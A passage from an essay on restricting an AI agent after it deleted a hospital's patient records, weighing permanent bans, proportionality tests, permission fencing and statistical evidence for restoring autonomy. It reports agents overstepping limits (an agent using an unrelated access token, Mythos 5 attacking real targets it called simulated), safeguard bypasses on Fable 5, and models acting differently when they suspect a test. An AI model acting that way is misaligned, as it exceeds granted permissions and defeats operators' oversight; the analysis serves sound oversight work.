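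The hospital can prevent this by requiring new evidence, not just another six months' wait, before each new review. In the simplest version of the model, a second review is pointless because sound agents always pass, so any agent that fails must be defective. If the review sometimes fails sound agents, a second one may be worthwhile, but only when there is new evidence, such as the discovery that the first test used the wrong label.

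Some losses are too large for a reviewable restriction to be the right choice. As *L* grows, the highest acceptable *q* shrinks in proportion, and if the loss is ruin in the sense that Taleb and colleagues use, no achievable *q* is low enough. Permanent revocation is then the better choice, provided that whatever replaces the agent doesn't carry the same danger. Losing one hospital's records is far less severe than ruin in this sense.

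### Bans that somebody can repeal

The last objection is that the dispute is only about the word "permanent". The directors could always repeal a permanent ban, so Policy A may be almost the same as an indefinite restriction, and its loss of 6 in the model may not be real.

This is partly true. If the directors would reopen the case when good evidence arrived, the restriction is indefinite, and calling it permanent is misleading. But then defenders of Policy A can't also claim the advantages of a binding commitment. If the directors would refuse to reopen the case, they lose the benefit of acting on that evidence.

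A ban can lose most of its option value through neglect, even if the directors would be willing to repeal it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites work by Adner and Levinthal on what makes a staged decision a genuine option: a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a meaningful decision at the later date. Under an ordinary permanent ban, nobody has the job of collecting evidence or putting the question to the board. The logs may disappear, and the developer may withdraw the model version, after which nobody can rerun the task. The directors could still lift the ban, but they would know no more than they did at the start, and in the two-period model the power to lift it then has no value.

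*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in compliance with their authorisation, recommends that operators specify how a system can return from suspension as clearly as they specify the steps that lead to one. The hospital could largely do this by setting a review date, naming a reviewer and providing a budget.

A permanent ban also might not last. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who must control a company that gains more from a risky technology, or suffers less from its harms, than society does. The best policy in the model is a cap on how far the company can expand its use of the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives from use or from the passage of time. This policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, and it is the only one of the policies with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later without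 having committed to it in advance. In the model, use of the technology can only expand, whereas a hospital can withdraw permissions, so the result doesn't transfer exactly. But it suggests that under Policy A, directors who receive strong evidence that the agent was sound will want to lift the ban, and their successors may do so in a hurry, without a procedure for checking that evidence.

If the hospital chooses Policy A anyway, it should at least keep the complete logs and ask the developer to preserve the model version. Both steps are probably a small burden compared with the loss, and a later board may need the logs and the model.

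## Which agent, which tasks, and for how long

Policy B is meant to fit the restriction to the error, so the hospital needs a way to check the fit. Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries face a similar problem when a government limits people's rights. They ask whether the measure serves its aim (suitability), whether a milder measure would do (necessity), and whether the harm outweighs the benefit (balance). The hospital can easily use the same tests, with one change to the third. Taking a permission away from an agent doesn't limit anybody's rights, so the harms that matter are those to patients, staff and the budget.

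### Applying the courts' tests

The hospital wants to prevent another permanent loss of patient records. Removing the agent's power to delete helps if the agent was at fault, but achieves very little if a technician mislabelled the volume, because whoever clears disk space next will read the same label.

A US government order of June 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge suitability. Amazon researchers had got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government responded by ordering export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If the government's aim was to keep that ability from foreigners,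 restricting two models did almost nothing to achieve it.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government may have worried more about what else the bypass could unlock. But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, reports that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Without a stated aim, outsiders can't tell whether the order served its purpose. The hospital should write down its own aim before it restricts anything.

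The order's effect was also much broader than its wording. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. A milder measure is available only if the means to apply it already exist, so a hospital that can't remove an agent's permissions one at a time will have to switch off the whole agent.

Even Policy B may be harsher than necessary. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes write staging, in which an agent changes a provisional record and the real one stays untouched. For deletions, the hospital could let the agent move volumes to a holding area on another server that empties after 30 days. If the agent moves ten volumes a day, averaging 20 gigabytes each, the holding area will contain about 6,000 gigabytes. At two cents a gigabyte per month, that costs $1,440 a year, compared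 with $18,250 for technicians to approve ten deletions a day. (The storage figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

If the holding area protects the records as well as a technician would, Policy B fails the necessity test. But it may not, because somebody has to notice a mistake within 30 days, and this hospital's staff didn't notice a broken backup for months.

For the balance test, the hospital should compare each restriction with the next narrower one, not with doing nothing. Under Policy A, technicians would approve all 200 tasks a day at a cost of $365,000 a year, which is $346,750 more than approving only deletions. The extra money buys protection against irreversible errors in the other 190 tasks. If such an error would cost $100 million, the money is well spent only if letting the agent do those tasks alone would raise the annual risk of one by more than about 0.35 percentage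 points. Comparing Policy A with doing nothing could make the extra spending look worthwhile when it isn't, because most of the apparent gain may come from approving the ten deletions.

A permanent restriction should also keep passing these tests for as long as it lasts. Policy A might pass in the first week, when nobody knows the cause of the error, and fail a month later because a milder measure is now enough.

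### What the ban attaches to

Suppose the hospital group runs the same agent at four sites, and the copy at one of them deleted the records. It isn't obvious what "the agent" refers to. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah whose trunks grow from one root system. Depending on why they are asking, someone could reasonably count each trunk as a tree or the whole grove as one organism, and the same question arises for a cutting planted elsewhere.

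For a ban, the choice of unit also determines how long "permanent" lasts.

| Unit | What the ban covers | What it misses | When a permanent ban ends in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running copy | A single process and its memory | Identical weights at the other sites | When the copy shuts down, perhaps the same day |
| One deployment | The model with its instructions, tools and permissions at one hospital | The same model elsewhere | When the hospital replaces the set-up |
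| A model version | Every copy of one set of weights | Successors with the same fault | When the developer releases a replacement |
| A model family | All versions, including future ones | Other companies' models with the same fault | When the developer drops or renames the family |
| A developer | Everything the company makes | Other companies' models with the same fault | When the company closes or sells its models |

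*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how hard it can be to identify an individual agent. In 2030, a home user asks an agent to speed up the internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can say which system approved the connection, and a permanent ban on the small agents would have no effect because they no longer exist.

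Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate two ways that sanctioning the wrong unit can fail. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins want the same thing and don't mind which of them gets it, one can take the punishment while the other carries on. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to group AI systems by their goals. They are mainly interested in deterrence, but a hospital that only wants to protect its records can ask the easier question of where the cause of the error is located.

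If the cause is a false note in one copy's memory, such as "volumes on this server are safe to delete", erasing the note or retiring that copy is enough. If the cause is a bad instruction or an excessive permission, the hospital only needs to restrict that deployment because, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* notes, the same model may have read-only access elsewhere.

If the fault is in the weights, the ban has to cover every copy of that version, because banning one copy would leave identical ones working at other sites. A ban that goes by name may be too narrow. For example, a ban on "Mythos 5" would not cover the same underlying model under the name Fable 5, although Fable's stronger safeguards might justify treating it differently. A developer could also retrain a model slightly and release it as a new version with the fault intact.

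Under a one-strike rule that permanently bans only the version that made the error, the hospital mostly has to wait for the next release. If it expects a replacement in six months, the ban costs it about $180,000 at $5 a task, compared with $7.3 million for a ban that covers every future version.

A ban on the whole family avoids that loophole but also excludes improved models. In Anthropic's simulated security tasks, Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. A ban on the developer makes sense if the cause lies in how the company trains or tests all its models, or if the company concealed the fault. A hospital would probably struggle to show either from a single deletion. A reasonable compromise is to ban the version and its successors, lifting the ban on each successor once it passes a test that recreates the situation in which the error occurred.

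*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes autonomy certificates that can lapse when the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change. This is a safe way to define a permission, because a changed agent loses it. But if a ban were defined the same way, the hospital could escape it by adding a tool and calling the result a new agent.

Lawyers could instead attach the restriction to a registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a framework in which each organisation that deals with an agent narrows that agent's standing after a verified breach. The sanction falls on a registered legal object tied to a legal person, so replacing the underlying model presumably wouldn't end it.

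### When restricting one task is enough

Restricting only deletion is enough if the cause of the error is specific to deletion. Suppose the agent didn't know that this hospital group keeps old scans on volumes whose names begin with "tmp", a leftover from a move between servers years ago. Somebody can tell the agent this, and since the fact concerns only one system, not knowing it is no reason to doubt how the agent installs security updates.

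If the agent had noticed that the name was ambiguous and guessed when it could have asked, the same habit could lead it to remove the wrong doctor's access or restart a server during an operation. A willingness to overstep can affect just as many tasks. The PocketOS agent used an access token from an unrelated file, which it could have done for almost any purpose.

Investigators can look for a general fault by giving the agent ambiguous tasks of other kinds. If it guesses in 40 of 100 ambiguous deletions and 35 of 100 ambiguous account removals, the problem isn't specific to deletion. If it guesses in only one of the account removals, a narrow restriction looks much safer, at least for accounts.

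Until somebody runs those tests, the hospital has to act on the probability that the fault is general. Suppose a general fault would add 2% a year to the risk of an irreversible error in the other tasks. The wider restriction is worthwhile if the expected added risk is above 0.35% a year, which means the chance that the fault is general must be more than about 17%. On the first morning, with no known cause, the chance could easily be that high. The hospital should probably have technicians approve everything for the first few days, then narrow the restriction to deletion if the tests go well. Staff could keep up with that many approvals for a week but not for a year. Policy B, as the hospital group first considered it, may therefore start too narrow.

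### How limits fail

A limit on one task works only if the agent can't get the same power another way. Credentials are a common weak point. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The written policy records both limits, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver anything to anyone, so the limits are lost even though no component has malfunctioned. At the hospital, permission to "delete temporary files on server 4" could become an administrator's login for server 4, which several other programs may share.

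Tools can also gain powers without changing their names. If the maker of a permitted tool adds a step that forwards data to an outside company, a list of permitted tools will still allow that tool, and the people who maintain the list may not notice the change. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks describe access controls but don't specify who writes the policies behind them. Reviewers judge each change separately, so the limits can loosen a little at a time.

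A third route is through other agents, since an agent that can't delete may be able to ask one that can. Limits on individual agents can also add up to more than anybody intended. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, and an agent delegates the purchase to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both obey their limits, and the user ends up with two. Similarly, if each of the hospital's four copies may delete 100 gigabytes a day, together they can delete 400.

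Revoking a permission doesn't cancel work already under way, so a deletion that the agent scheduled yesterday may still run tonight. If a deletion request timed out, the hospital can block a second attempt, but it won't know whether the first went through until somebody asks the storage company. Perez describes a related problem with stopping agents altogether, which is that the developer, the operator and the infrastructure company can each halt only part of the system.

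The best protection is to enforce limits outside the model. Perez notes that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, which a separate program with access to the account carries out. The hospital can revoke that program's credentials whatever the model writes. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* recommends "tool fencing", where the tool itself rejects any call outside set bounds before executing it. Fencing works equally well against mistakes and deliberate overstepping, but only for the tools that someone has fenced.

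### What can change during a suspension

A surgeon suspended for six months may retrain, rest or become more careful. A model with fixed weights does not change during a suspension, so it will produce the same range of outputs for the same input afterwards.

A suspended agent may have no record of its suspension. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, and points out that many agents remember nothing from one interaction to the next. Sanctions have to work by blocking access, since the agent may learn nothing from them. *Law at the Speed of AI* bases one of its sanctions on the story of Cephu, an accomplished hunter whose band punished him until he rejoined it, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether signals of disapproval change what an AI agent does later.

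Restricting an agent for a fixed period makes sense only if someone learns or changes something before the period ends, for example by finding the cause of the error, releasing new weights or repairing the backups. Otherwise the risk may even grow, because technicians will have added servers and renamed volumes during the restriction.

Johnson builds a version of this idea into the agents' reputation scores. An agent's score is α/(α + β), where α rises with good outcomes and β with bad ones. While the agent is inactive, both numbers shrink in the same proportion, so its score stays the same but rests on less evidence. At the decay rate in Johnson's simulation, an α of 95 and a β of 5 fall to about 35 and 1.8 after 100 idle rounds. The score is still 0.95, but it rests on a little over a third as much evidence.

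A time limit can still be a useful check on whoever imposes the restriction. Perez cites the US Clean Air Act, which lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order on its own for up to 60 days when a lawsuit is impracticable. The limit exists because no court has approved the order, not because the factory is expected to reform in that time. A hospital could similarly let any technician suspend the agent for 72 hours, after which a manager would have to confirm the suspension.

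An important difference between these arrangements is what happens if everybody forgets about the case. The agent gets its power back if the restriction has a fixed term or expires unless somebody renews it, although a renewal date at least prompts somebody to look. The agent stays restricted if its permission expires unless somebody renews it, or if the restriction lasts until a condition is met, such as "until the agent passes a rerun of the deletion".

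After an irreversible error, the agent should stay restricted if people forget to review its case, so the hospital should prefer restrictions that lift only when a condition is met, or permissions that expire unless renewed. A condition still needs a review date, or nobody may ever check whether it has been met, but the hospital needn't promise that the agent will regain any permissions on that date.

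Johnson uses a deadline to put pressure on the operator. An agent that seems to be malfunctioning goes into quarantine, where it has less influence, and can return to full participation once somebody repairs it. If nobody does so in time, the agent faces the ordinary sanctions, which escalate from warnings to a ban. That seems a sensible use of a deadline, but Johnson's simulation never used the sanctions, so there is no evidence yet that they work.

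The government lifted the export controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, once Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), rather than on a date set in advance. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during routine coding. So an operator can sometimes fix a problem by changing the systems around a model. Access to Mythos 5 returned in stages, starting with a group of US organisations.

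Few laws provide for this kind of return. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specified when operation may resume.

### Earning permissions by record

Some operators may prefer to adjust an agent's powers continuously based on its record. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a four-tier scheme of this kind in detail.

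| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Anything, with checks only afterwards |

The scheme works as follows:

1. Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests.
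2. The system scores the agent over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%.
3. To move up, the agent must keep its score five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole window of 50 actions. Entering the top tier therefore takes a score of 96.
4. The agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor, or if the system detects text planted to redirect it.
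5. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tier by refusing forbidden calls and hiding the tools that the agent may not use.

The scheme also stops a restricted agent from getting around its limits by delegating to a trusted one. When one agent delegates to another, the action gets the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

This scheme suits frequent, recoverable errors but is poorly suited to rare disasters. An agent that mishandles one support ticket in ten will do so about five times in 50 actions, which will lower its score noticeably. But suppose each part of the score is a simple average, and an agent with an otherwise perfect record deletes the patient records and gets zero on every measure for that action. Its score falls from 100 to 98. The agent stays in the top tier, since 98 is high enough even to enter it. The safety floor would have to be above 98 to catch the error, and AWS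 doesn't say where to set it. At 200 actions a day, the deletion drops out of the window after six hours.

An error-free window is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. A defective agent that makes one serious error per 100 tasks has about a 60% chance of completing 50 without one. During probation the agent can only read and list, so its first promotion is based on a record with no deletions. An agent with a hidden fault could easily reach the top tier. When the safety score falls below its floor, the scheme also reinstalls the last stable version of the agent, but this won't help if that version uses the same faulty weights.

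AWS acknowledges that scoring an action afterwards can't undo the damage, so its scheme also checks each call before it runs, flags destructive tools and records the earlier state so that operators can recover from mistakes. These features would protect the hospital better than the tiers would. The planted test cases that the scheme mixes into ordinary work would also protect it better than the tiers, if some of them simulated a full server on which every volume was needed.

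The hospital could use the tiers for restarts and routine updates, where mistakes are common enough to count and usually easy to repair. It should exclude permanent deletion from the tiers, so that the agent can't gain permission to delete through any score. The hospital should decide on that permission separately, based on evidence of how the agent handles deletions.

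## The evidence needed to restore autonomy

A safe test can show that the risk from a crude defect has gone, contrary to Premise 4 in the case for Policy A. An agent that makes a serious error once in 100 tasks has only a one in 500 chance of completing 620 simulated tasks without one. In the two-period model, a review that passed one in every 500 defective agents was just good enough even when missing records cost the hospital 10,000.

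The premise is much stronger for rare errors. With autonomy worth $50 a task and a possible loss of $100 million, the hospital needed a risk below 5 in 10 million per task. Showing that takes a very long record.

### The rule of three

If each trial of the agent independently has a chance *p* of ending in a serious error, the chance of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The hospital wants a clean record so long that an agent with risk *p* would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, *n* is about 3/*p*.

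Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients had a stroke, the company can claim only that the risk is below one in 1,000.

If one error occurs, the hospital needs the chance of *at most one* error to be 5%, which happens when *np* is about 4.74 instead of 3.

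| Risk to rule out, per task | Trials with no error | Trials with one error | Time for one agent with no error, at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 41 years |
| 5 in 10 million | 6 million | 9.5 million | 82 years |

The original deletion should be counted unless somebody has changed the agent since or shown that the cause lay elsewhere. If it is counted, the hospital would need the longer record, but that record could include the agent's clean tasks from before the deletion.

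A fairly safe agent can easily fail such a test. If its true risk of error is one in 2 million per trial, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need a risk of about one in 28 million.

### What the rule assumes

The trials have to resemble real use. Clearing the same log folder a million times provides little more evidence than clearing it once, and almost none about how the agent behaves on a full server where every file matters.

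The agent also has to stay the same. A new model version, a rewritten instruction or an extra tool can introduce new faults, so earlier trials may no longer count. If the developer releases a new version every six months, one hospital's agent completes about 36,500 tasks before it is replaced. A perfect record on those tasks rules out only risks above about one in 12,000 per task.

Finally, somebody has to notice the errors, or a clean record might only mean that nobody looked.

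The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state what it covers. "The agent is reliable" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be "This version, with these tools, does not delete patient records when it clears disk space on our servers." Evidence for that claim would justify restoring only the agent's permission to clear disk space on those servers.

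### Lessons from aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still leave the estimate of its failure rate very uncertain.

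Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that if an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program, and it then runs for some time without failing, it has only a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. If the hospital's developer retrains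 the model, the new version needs its own long record of running without failure.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, does the same calculation for driverless cars. Americans suffer 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars.

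Ten years later, one company has nearly reached the smaller figure. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But those miles include a crash in September 2025, described in the news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck him. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but if the death counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles for fatal crashes to be assessed separately.

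The record is much more convincing for more common harms. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Kalra and Paddock had expected common harms to be easier to test, since they calculated that a few million miles could be enough to test injury and crash rates.

Waymo removed the drivers before its cars had driven 275 million miles. It approves each software release using a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and then uses the driving record to check that its approval process works. Most of the evidence about serious crashes therefore came from trips with passengers on public roads. To collect evidence in the same way, the hospital would have to let the agent delete files again.

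### Combining other evidence with testing

The hospital usually knows something about an agent before testing it, such as how the developer's earlier models performed. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if all ten of a developer's earlier products met a standard, and the observer had no other information, the chance that the next one will meet it is 11 in 12, or about 92%. That is encouraging, but far too low for a task where an error could cost $100 million. They found that adding a long test without failures to this evidence increases confidence only modestly.

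In their follow-up paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who took their work to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

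Littlewood and Strigini also wanted engineers to distinguish evidence that a program rarely fails from evidence that it has no fault. This distinction could greatly reduce the number of trials the hospital needs. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that the wrong label fully explains the deletion, and think there is a 10% chance that the agent has a fault that would cause an error in one trial in 1,000. About 4,700 clean trials would then reduce the expected risk to one in a million, compared with the 3 million that the rule of three requires.

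The saving comes entirely from what the investigators believed at the start. If there is also a 1% chance of a fault that the trials can't trigger, no number of clean trials will reduce it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think that such uncertainty is inevitable and that safety claims will continue to depend on expert judgement (*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, 2011). If the hospital is 99% sure that the agent is safe but has no idea how an unsafe agent would behave, the chance of an error on the very next task could be as high as 1%, because in the worst case an unsafe agent would make an error immediately.

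Prior evidence is also scarcest for the most serious harms. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a rate, and that tests of whether models are inclined to cause one are still too immature to provide the missing evidence.

### How reliable are today's agents?

Researchers have begun to measure agents' reliability directly, though on a far smaller scale than the rule of three requires. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

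Reliability improved only slightly over those two years, although accuracy rose considerably. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness wherever the model allowed it. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning also made many agents perform worse. The most recent models, however, broke rules much less often.

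These tests can identify a bad agent, but a good result isn't enough evidence to trust an agent with dangerous work. Even a perfect score on all 825 runs of the assistant tasks would show only that the failure rate is below one in 275, and the true limit is higher because the runs include five attempts at each task, which aren't independent. The tests also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 customer service tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in them.

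Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from a sandbox, where it can do no damage, to real work. They warn against treating a high score as sufficient, and they keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. A hospital could reasonably use such scores to reject agents, and ask for different evidence before letting any that pass delete patient records.

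### The testing dilemma

Testing the agent on live records would risk the harm that the hospital wants to prevent. If the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying records in each trial, 3 million live trials have a 95% chance of destroying records at least once. The expected loss is $300 million, twice the $150 million that the work would be worth. The high chance of a disaster follows from the rule of three, because a run of trials without a disaster is convincing only if a dangerous agent would probably have caused one in that many trials.

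A thousand hospitals using the same version could complete 3 million tasks in 15 days, but sharing the work would not reduce the expected number of disasters.

Trials with nothing at stake are safe, but they may not predict how the agent will behave when the stakes are real, especially if it has a hidden fault. The hospital can narrow the gap between trials and real work in several ways, and it will probably need more than one.

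### Simulated servers

Butler and Finelli made one exception to their pessimism, for programs that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, reaching their target would take only about 1.3 years of testing. The hospital's agent makes about ten deletions a day, so simulation could help it too. If a simulated deletion takes two minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent could complete 3 million in about four days. At an assumed 50 cents each, the simulations would cost $1.5 million, as much as having technicians approve every deletion for 82 years. A developer could justify the expense more easily than the hospital could, because the results would be useful to all the developer's customers.

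Testers can save most of that money by concentrating on dangerous situations. If only one task in 1,000 could destroy records, they can show that the overall risk is below one in a million by showing that the risk in those tasks is below one in 1,000, which takes 3,000 trials without a failure. This works only if they know which situations are dangerous. When they do, simulation can find faults quickly, as it did when Mythos 5 caused severe harm in about four out of five of Anthropic's simulated runs.

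Simulation is less useful for showing that no fault remains. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up limit how much anyone can claim from them. A simulated server might lack the misleading volume names left from an old move, or the scoring program might miss a bad deletion.

AI models may also suspect that they are being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the simulations and is careful in all of those. Then only 300,000 of 3 million trials show how it behaves when it thinks the server is real, and a clean record rules out only risks above one in 100,000. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the most dramatic scenarios are probably the easiest to recognise. If the model recognises every simulation, the trials may show nothing about its behaviour on real servers.

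Suspecting a simulation can also make an agent less careful, as when Mythos 5 attacked real targets after writing that they were simulated. A good result in simulation is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one. The hospital can partly check whether the agent behaves differently in simulation by replaying real jobs there. If the agent is noticeably more careful in the replays than it was on the original jobs, the hospital shouldn't rely on its simulated record.

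### Proposals that a technician approves

Under an approval rule, the hospital can judge the agent's proposals on real servers and files. Kalra and Paddock describe a similar practice among developers of driverless cars. Trained operators sat behind the wheel ready to take over, and engineers later worked out what the car would have done without them.

This makes the trials realistic, but it produces few of them. At ten deletions a day, a year without a bad proposal rules out only risks above about one in 1,200 per deletion. A thousand hospitals sharing their records could rule out risks above one in a million after 300 days without a bad proposal, provided they used the same version of the agent in similar ways.

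The record's accuracy also depends on the technicians. If they unknowingly approve one bad proposal in ten, the hospital undercounts the agent's mistakes and may also lose files. When they do reject a bad deletion, nobody learns whether the agent would have stopped there or gone on to delete the next volume. This matters because some models behave worst several steps into a task.

### Deletions that staff can reverse

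The hospital could instead let the agent move volumes to the 30-day holding area without asking anyone. The agent then acts alone on the live system, so the hospital can see how it behaves after a mistake as well as before one. The trials count as evidence only if somebody inspects the holding area, because a volume that nobody asks for may still contain patient records.

If the agent knows about the holding area, it may be less careful than it would be with permanent deletion, and its mistakes there may make the risk look greater than it is. The hospital could leave the holding area out of the agent's instructions, although the agent might find out about it from the server's settings.

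If the holding area works well, the hospital has less reason to let the agent delete permanently again, since the holding area costs little to run and removing it would bring little benefit. Some actions have no such substitute. A mail server can hold an email for an hour, but once a stranger has received a scan, the disclosure can't be undone.

### Finding the cause

Investigators can sometimes show why the error happened. Suppose the agent usually deletes the volume when the label reads "temporary", but never does so in 3,000 varied reruns with the correct label. The wrong label then explains the deletion, and with correct labels the risk in situations like these is below one in 1,000. This evidence, together with a check of every label in the hospital, could justify restoring the agent's power to delete long before it had completed millions of tasks.

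Such evidence applies only to the fault that investigators found and doesn't show that the agent has no others. It is harder to get when the cause is in the model's weights, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. A repair should have to pass tests that nobody used in developing it, because the developer may have fixed only the examples it was looking at.

### Barriers outside the agent

The hospital needs less evidence about the agent if something else prevents its errors from becoming disasters. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini reported that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed a lower risk had to get it from separate safety mechanisms.

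The hospital could do this with a backup that the agent can't reach. Suppose the backup fails to restore a volume one time in 100. The agent's own risk could then be as high as one in 10,000 while the overall risk stayed at one in a million. Showing this would take 30,000 clean trials of the agent, plus 300 successful restorations to show that the backup is reliable enough. The total is 30,300 trials instead of 3 million, and most of them could be ordinary work, because a single deletion would no longer be a disaster.

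The calculation assumes that the agent and the backup fail independently, which is often untrue. The hospital's agent used to clear disk space and check the backups, so one fault could have affected both. Using a second AI model to check each deletion may help less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Both models could easily misidentify a confusingly named volume.

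Safeguards can also stop working over time, as this hospital's backup job did, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend checking whether they remain effective. The hospital should make the agent's permission to delete depend on a recent successful restoration from backup, so that the permission lapses if the backups stop working.

### When the condition may never be met

For some tasks, none of this evidence will be enough. Suppose an agent can send patient records to outside organisations, its last error exposed thousands of people, and investigators can't explain it. Nobody can recall records once they are sent, having staff approve each transfer produces too few trials, and the model may recognise a simulation. If the hospital insists on a risk below 1 in 2 million, it needs 6 million representative trials of a version that the developer will withdraw in six months. The agent will probably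 be withdrawn before it meets this condition, which would make the restriction permanent in practice.

Premise 4 is therefore roughly right for the highest-stakes tasks, at least with current methods, but it doesn't justify Policy A for the agent's other work. The same agent could be allowed to restart crashed services on its own after a few hundred error-free trials, since a failed restart does little harm and staff can repeat it.

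A conditional restriction can end when the facts change, even for the highest-stakes tasks. If the hospital found a way to cut the worst possible loss from $100 million to $100,000, the break-even risk would rise to 5 in 10,000 and the agent would need only 6,000 clean trials, which would take a month at 200 a day. Under Policy A, the agent would stay restricted however small the possible loss became. Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty about driverless cars to remain even with better tests, so they recommend rules designed from the outset to change with the technology.

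The hospital should write down the number and type of trials before testing begins. Otherwise, managers who want the agent back can stop testing after the first long run without an error and treat it as proof.

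## How each rule changes the behaviour of agents and operators

A restriction rule creates incentives that can affect the agent, the people who build and run it, and the officials who apply the rule. At the hospital group, the developer builds the agent, the IT department runs it, and the board applies the rule. A threat that makes the developer more careful may have no effect on the agent and may lead the IT department to hide mistakes.

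### When one error costs everything

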